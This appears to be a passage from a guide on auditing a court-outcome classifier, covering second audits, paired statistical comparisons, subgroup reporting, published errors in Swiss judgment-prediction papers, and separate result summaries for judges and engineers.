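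Suppose an advice website shows predictions of dismissal for a canton only if the 95% upper bound on their error rate is at most 10%. In one canton, 28 of 400 predictions are wrong and the bound is just under 10%, so the website can show them. In another, four of 50 are wrong and the bound is about 17%, so it can't, although the observed error rates are 7% and 8%.

For Swiss public law, the safest choice is not to use the classifier. The performance gap would remain, but nobody would rely on the weak predictions. Appellants in public law would get no benefit from the tool, and they could still wait longer if penal-law appeals moved ahead of theirs.

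In Arvenia, criminal appeals are a quarter of the caseload, and the classifier predicts approval for about 28% of them. If the court moved those predicted approvals ahead of all other cases and read them after four months, the other cases would wait about 10.5 months instead of ten. The court can avoid longer waits in other areas of law by sorting criminal appeals only within their own queue.

### The second audit

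A remedy that helps one group can harm another, so the court needs a second audit before it relies on the changed classifier. The auditor can't reuse the first test set, because the supplier has seen the results and may have adjusted the classifier to those cases, even unintentionally. In Arvenia, the first audit used the appeals from 2023 to 2025, and the auditor needs those from 2026 to retest the weak provinces, so the second audit uses appeals from 2027 and 2028. A court could avoid waiting for new cases by setting aside some decided cases before the first audit, though this would make the first test set smaller.

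The auditor runs three classifiers on the same appeals: the old one, a version retrained on recent cases by the old method, and the version with the remedy. Without the second, the auditor couldn't tell whether a gain came from the remedy or from newer training data.

Testing on the same appeals also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose 120 of the administrative appeals from 2027 succeed. The old classifier finds 66 of them and the new one 78, a gain of 10 percentage points. The new classifier finds 20 that the old one missed, and misses eight that the old one found. With *b* = 20, *c* = 8 and *n* = 120:

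Standard error of the gain = √[ *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n* ] / *n* ≈ 4.3 percentage points

The margin of error is about 8.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. If the auditor had tested the two classifiers on different sets of 120 approvals, the margin would have been about 12 points and the same gain would have been inconclusive.

The supplier should also repeat the training several times. In one of the five runs by El Kacemi and colleagues, the penalty seemed to raise macro-F1 by 1.4 points, but macro-F1 fell by 1.4 points on average across all five. As a control, the supplier can train again with shuffled group labels. If the gain is just as large, the group information did not cause it.

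The auditor then repeats every comparison in the original plan, including those the old classifier passed. Chalkidis and colleagues report each method's scores only for the attribute it was meant to equalise, so their results don't show whether scores for any area of law fell when the Italian score rose. The auditor also repeats the edit tests, because joint training raised the Italian score but made predictions depend more on the lower court's name.

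One year of appeals may be enough to show an improvement, but certifying that the remaining gap is acceptable takes longer. After two years, with 240 approvals each in administrative and criminal law, the margin of error on the gap is about nine points, so the auditor can certify that the gap is below 12 points only if the observed gap is below about three.

The court also limits the number of attempts. If a useless remedy has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten such remedies passes is 40%. Before the second audit, the Arvenian court signs these rules:

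| Result | What the court will do |
|---|---|
| The group meets the original limits, and the auditor can rule out a loss of more than 10 points in every main group | Use the new classifier for the group |
| The group has clearly gained, but the gap may still exceed 12 points | Keep reading its appeals in order of arrival and test on another year of cases |
| Any main group has clearly become worse | Reject the new classifier |
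| Two remedies, each tested on new cases, bring no clear gain | Stop, and leave the group out until the supplier has evidence of a different cause |

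## Reporting subgroup results

The audit report needs more than a list of group scores. The Arvenian court can apply its rules only if the report shows whether each group meets them, and outsiders need enough detail to repeat the calculation before they can trust the result.

When Medvedeva and McBride reviewed papers on judgment prediction, they couldn't tell for three of them whether the input would have been available before the judgment, because the data were private. One paper used the value of the claim as an input without making clear whether this was the sum the claimant had asked for or the sum established during the proceedings.

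### What a report should contain

The usual starting point is the model card, a short document published with a model, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Medvedeva and McBride recommend model cards for outcome prediction because the cards cover the intended user and use, the benefits and the harms. In their own checklist, they ask developers to name the user, the purpose and the stage of the proceedings, and to check that the test data match the information that user would have at that stage. They also ask developers to decide what explanations the user needs and to consider possible harm to individuals and to the law. The checklist has no items on groups, sample sizes or uncertainty.

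Roy and colleagues cover much of what is missing. For each patient attribute, they report the largest gap, the number of positive cases in the smallest group and the smallest gap the data could reliably reveal. They argue that reporting only gap sizes or only p-values is misleading. In their simulated data, the gap in error rates between racial groups averaged 27 points and was significant for 11 of 16 diseases. The gap between food-security groups averaged 18.5 points but was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine positive cases, compared with 123 in the smallest food-security group.

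The table combines these recommendations with the earlier audit steps. The last column shows what a reader can find out about the 2021 Swiss classifier.

| Item | What to state | Published for the Swiss classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Who uses the prediction, when, for what and with which input | Several possible users. The input comes from finished judgments. |
| Model version | Software version, training run and cut-off | Averages over five training runs |
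| Data | Dataset version, dates of each split, and which date counts | Dates of each split. "Year" is the year of publication. |
| Groups | Source of each label, and any pooling | Canton from the text, area of law from the chamber |
| Missing labels | Their number, and a score for the unlabelled cases | 11,048 decisions (13%) have no canton. No score. |
| Group sizes | Test cases and approvals in each group | Test cases and approval rates by area. For cantons, training cases and approval rates. |
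| Errors by outcome | A confusion matrix for each group | None |
| Uncertainty | An interval for each score and each gap | Only the variation between training runs |
| Simple baseline | The score for always predicting dismissal, in each group | By language only |
| Comparisons | Which ones the auditor planned before scoring | Not stated |
| Known limits | Where nobody should rely on the results | Some in the papers |

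In May 2024, the social impact, biases and other known limitations sections of the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, still contained only the placeholder "More Information Needed". The page also gives the number of German training decisions as 35,452 in one place and 35,458 in another. The difference is trivial, but because of it auditors should state which copy of the data they used and count the cases in it.

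Missing labels are easy to overlook. The code page for the FairLex benchmark by Chalkidis and colleagues lists nine Swiss court regions and no missing values, but their paper reports scores for only eight. Those eight contain 50,185 of the 59,709 training decisions, so the ninth "region" probably consists of the 9,524 decisions whose region nobody could identify.

### The Swiss results as a report table

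The table below reconstructs the results by area of law for the German test cases, using figures that Niklaus and colleagues published in 2021. The ± values beside the scores are standard deviations over five training runs.

| | Public | Penal | Social | Civil | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 2,587 | 2,900 | 2,661 | 1,574 | Published, with social law corrected from 661 |
| Approvals | 533 | 609 | 514 | 260 | Calculated from approval rates |
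| Accuracy | 64.8 ± 8.1 | 88.4 ± 1.0 | 75.4 ± 3.9 | 78.9 ± 3.8 | Published |
| Accuracy, always dismissal | 79.4 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 83.5 | Calculated |
| Macro-F1 | 53.7 ± 3.0 | 82.6 ± 2.5 | 69.4 ± 2.5 | 65.9 ± 2.8 | Published |
| Macro-F1, always dismissal | 44.3 | 44.1 | 44.7 | 45.5 | Calculated |
| Macro-F1, BERT with 512 tokens | 53.1 ± 1.8 | 74.8 ± 1.5 | 65.2 ± 2.6 | 55.5 ± 1.0 | Published |
| Approvals found | 38% | 73% | 81% | 52% | Rough estimate |
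| Margin of error on approvals found | ±4 points | ±4 points | ±3 points | ±6 points | Rough estimate, sampling only |
| Dismissals found | 72% | 92% | 74% | 84% | Rough estimate |
| Sampling interval for macro-F1 | – | – | – | – | Not recoverable |
| AUROC and calibration | – | – | – | – | Not recoverable |

Penal law is the only area where the classifier is more accurate than always predicting dismissal. In public law, it is almost 15 points less accurate than that baseline. The published scores don't show either result. Reading up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512 raises macro-F1 by ten points in civil law and eight in penal law, but by less than one in public law.

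The misprinted figure of 661 test cases would give social law only about 128 approvals and double the margin of error on the share of those approvals that the classifier found.

The estimated shares of approvals found come from the published accuracy and macro-F1. Take 1,000 cases with *C* correct predictions and *E* errors, and let *a* be the number of approvals found. Then:

Macro-F1 = ½ × [ 2*a* / (2*a* + *E*) + 2(*C* − *a*) / (2(*C* − *a*) + *E*) ]

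In public law, *C* is 648, *E* is 352 and macro-F1 is 0.537, so *a* is about 79, or 38% of the 206 approvals. The equation's other solution, 569, is impossible because it exceeds the number of approvals.

The last two rows need the model's output for every case. Developers could publish this in a file with one line per test case, giving the case number, the group labels, the court's outcome and the model's score. Anyone could then calculate the missing figures or choose a different measure.

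### Errors in published results

Reports of group results contain many numbers, and some of them are wrong. The table lists errors in three papers on the Swiss data.

| Paper | Printed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chalkidis and colleagues | A 16.2-point gap between male and female applicants in Strasbourg | The scores are 54.4 and 60.6, a gap of 6.2 |
| Same | 66.8 for Eastern Switzerland, 56.4 for the Federation | The results table has 73.6 and 63.9. The printed scores belong to Beijing and Sichuan. |
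| Same | Penal law makes up 41% of Italian cases | Penal law is 16% of the Italian decisions. The 41% fits public law. |
| Same | 4,187 male applicants in the training data | Another table has 4,407 |
| Niklaus and colleagues, 2021 | 27,003 dismissals in the German training data | The totals require 27,083 |
| Niklaus and colleagues, 2022 | Gaps between languages of 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 points for three models | The scores give 1.9, 3.1 and 1.9 |
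| Same | 57.1 ± 0.4 as the earlier Italian score | The 2021 paper has 57.1 ± 6.1 |

The mix-up between Swiss and Chinese regions is hard to notice because the wrong scores give a gap of 10.4 points, close to the correct 9.7. The errors in the 2022 paper affect its conclusions more. Niklaus and colleagues describe a joint model with adapters as the most even across languages, but it ties with two others once the gaps are corrected. The misprinted ±0.4 makes the old Italian score look more stable than it was.

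Summary sentences can also leave out the worst-served group. Chalkidis and colleagues write that scores in the other Swiss areas of law are about 10–20% lower than in penal law, but the score in public law is 26.5 points lower. The 2021 paper reports that the long-text BERT models outscored the linear model by about 10 points of macro-F1 across languages, but the lead was at most six points in Italian, the language with the least data.

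The online version of the FairLex paper still contains the errors listed here, and its code page had no correction notice in November 2024. Anyone who reuses a published gap should therefore recalculate it from the group scores.

Readers can catch most of these errors with simple arithmetic. With two groups, for example, the standard deviation is half the gap. Chalkidis and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.1 for applicants' gender, which confirms the gap of 6.2. The same check shows that their two gaps for the Strasbourg states contradict each other, but not which one is right.

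No single check catches every error. The average accuracy across the German areas of law, weighted by the number of cases, should be close to the overall accuracy of 77.1. It is 77.0 with 2,661 social-law cases and 77.4 with the misprinted 661, so a reader who used only this check would probably miss the misprint, but adding up the cases reveals it immediately.

Roy and colleagues release scripts that produce every number in their paper, which prevents copying errors but not mistakes in the method. One row of their sample-size table gives a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap, but lists the smallest detectable gap as 1.6 points. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a sample that can reliably detect a 1.6-point gap would almost never miss a five-point one.

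### Very small groups

If the classifier finds two of the three approvals from Appenzell Outer-Rhodes, the report should give the count, "2 of 3", and add "too few to assess". A percentage would encourage readers to compare the result with those of larger cantons. A shaded map would be worse, because it would make Appenzell's 67% look as reliable as Geneva's figure.

If nobody knows how well the classifier works in a canton, leaving that canton out of the report would hide this. When the auditor has merged it with a neighbour, the report should name the cantons in the merged group and state whether the audit plan provided for the merger.

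Roy and colleagues set a good example in how they report gaps across combinations of race and insurance. These gaps were the largest in their data, averaging 70 points, but the combinations had very few positive cases and the plan did not include a test for them. They describe the gaps without claiming them as findings.

### Null results

Niklaus and colleagues write in the introduction to their 2021 paper that there is "no sign" of fluctuation across years. Readers could take this to mean that the classifier doesn't get worse with age. It would be more informative to write, "Macro-F1 fell by about two points between 2017 and 2020, but the true change could be anything from a gain of one point to a loss of five."

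According to Roy and colleagues, a clean audit result can mean that there is no gap, that the audit looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small. Auditors should report which of these they can rule out. To check whether a group was too small, Roy and colleagues divide the observed gap by the smallest gap they could reliably detect with the data. For age, this ratio was only 0.34, so the data were too sparse to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. Across their 15 attributes, the ratio correlated more strongly than the raw gap with how often a difference was significant (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.56).

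### Gaps without an explanation

Authors often feel obliged to explain a difference between subgroups, and a guess can seem better established as others repeat it. For example, Chalkidis and colleagues repeat the explanation that Swiss penal case law is more uniform, "according to Niklaus et al.", without mentioning that it was only the opinion of experts. Someone who read only their paper might assume that Niklaus and colleagues had measured the uniformity.

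Automated diagnosis can also give false confidence. Roy and colleagues built a tool that attributes a performance gap either to the model's reliance on misleading features or to errors in the recorded outcomes. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong list of features, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model caused the gap, and nothing in its output showed that it had failed.

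A report should therefore allow gaps to be recorded as unexplained. For the 9.7-point gap between Eastern Switzerland and the Federation, an accurate entry would be: "Differences in the areas of law may account for two or three points. We don't know the cause of the rest. Nobody has compared the types of offence."

### Why ranking cantons misleads

A ranking always puts some canton last, and readers may take this as a criticism of that canton's courts, although the score measures only the classifier's performance.

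The ranking of regions also depends on the model. Niklaus and colleagues (2022) tested five models trained on all eight Swiss regions. Eastern Switzerland ranked first with three of them, and North-western Switzerland and the Région lémanique with one each. In two of the five rankings, only 0.2 points separated first place from third. Ticino ranged from fourth to seventh.

Some of the ranking held across all five models, with the same three regions in the top three places and the Federation last. Roy and colleagues found something similar in their simulated data. The same four social and economic attributes had the largest gaps for all 16 diseases, but the three largest gaps came in the same order for only seven. It is therefore safer to report which subgroups are at the top or bottom than to give their exact ranks. Even these groupings are uncertain for the Swiss regions, because all five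 models used the same test cases.

The ranking of subgroups can also change with the measure. Among the German areas of law, penal law has the highest macro-F1, but social law has the highest estimated share of approvals found. Public law is lowest on both measures.

The report should list cantons alphabetically or by number of test cases, with an interval beside each score. Jura has the highest macro-F1 among the French-language origins, but the test set has only about 22 approvals from Jura, so its first place means very little.

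### One result, two readers

Suppose the Arvenian auditor has finished the first audit. Administrative and criminal appeals each have 1,800 test cases, including 360 approvals. The classifier correctly predicts 211 of the administrative approvals and 263 of the criminal ones. The judges need to know what to do with the predictions, and the supplier's engineers need enough detail to reproduce the result and look for a cause.

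**For judges**

> The classifier misses more successful appeals in administrative law than in criminal law. Out of every 100 appeals that the court approved, it predicted approval for about 59 in administrative law and 73 in criminal law. The true difference is probably between 8 and 21 percentage points, and the court's limit is 12, so we can't yet say whether the classifier is good enough for administrative appeals. Until we have tested more cases, we recommend reading administrative appeals in order of arrival. A prediction of dismissal doesn't mean that an administrative appeal is hopeless, because about one in eight appeals with that prediction succeeded. We don't know the cause of the difference between the two areas of law.

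**For engineers**

> We tested version 1.3 of the model (training run 2, cut-off 0.50), trained on data from 2014–2022, on all appeals from 2023–2025, using the text as filed. In administrative appeals, it found 211 approvals and missed 149, and it got 1,094 dismissals right and 346 wrong. In criminal appeals, it found 263 approvals and missed 97, and it got 1,195 dismissals right and 245 wrong. Recall for approvals was 14.4 points lower in administrative appeals, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 21.3, assuming independent cases and without adjustment for the three planned comparisons. This result is inconclusive because the interval includes our tolerance of 12 points. Accuracy on administrative appeals was 72.5%, compared with 80% for always predicting dismissal. Recall there fell from 65% in 2023 (78 of 120) to 55% in 2024–2025 (133 of 240). The interval for this 9.6-point fall is −1 to 20,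 so we can't tell whether the 2024 procedure act made a difference. We ask that nobody tune the model on these test cases.

The judges' version leaves out macro-F1 and the confusion matrix but keeps the uncertainty, which is the reason for the instruction to read administrative appeals in order of arrival. The auditor should write or approve both versions. If a press officer shortened "inconclusive" to "no breach of the limit found", the wording would be technically correct but might lead judges to start relying on the predictions.
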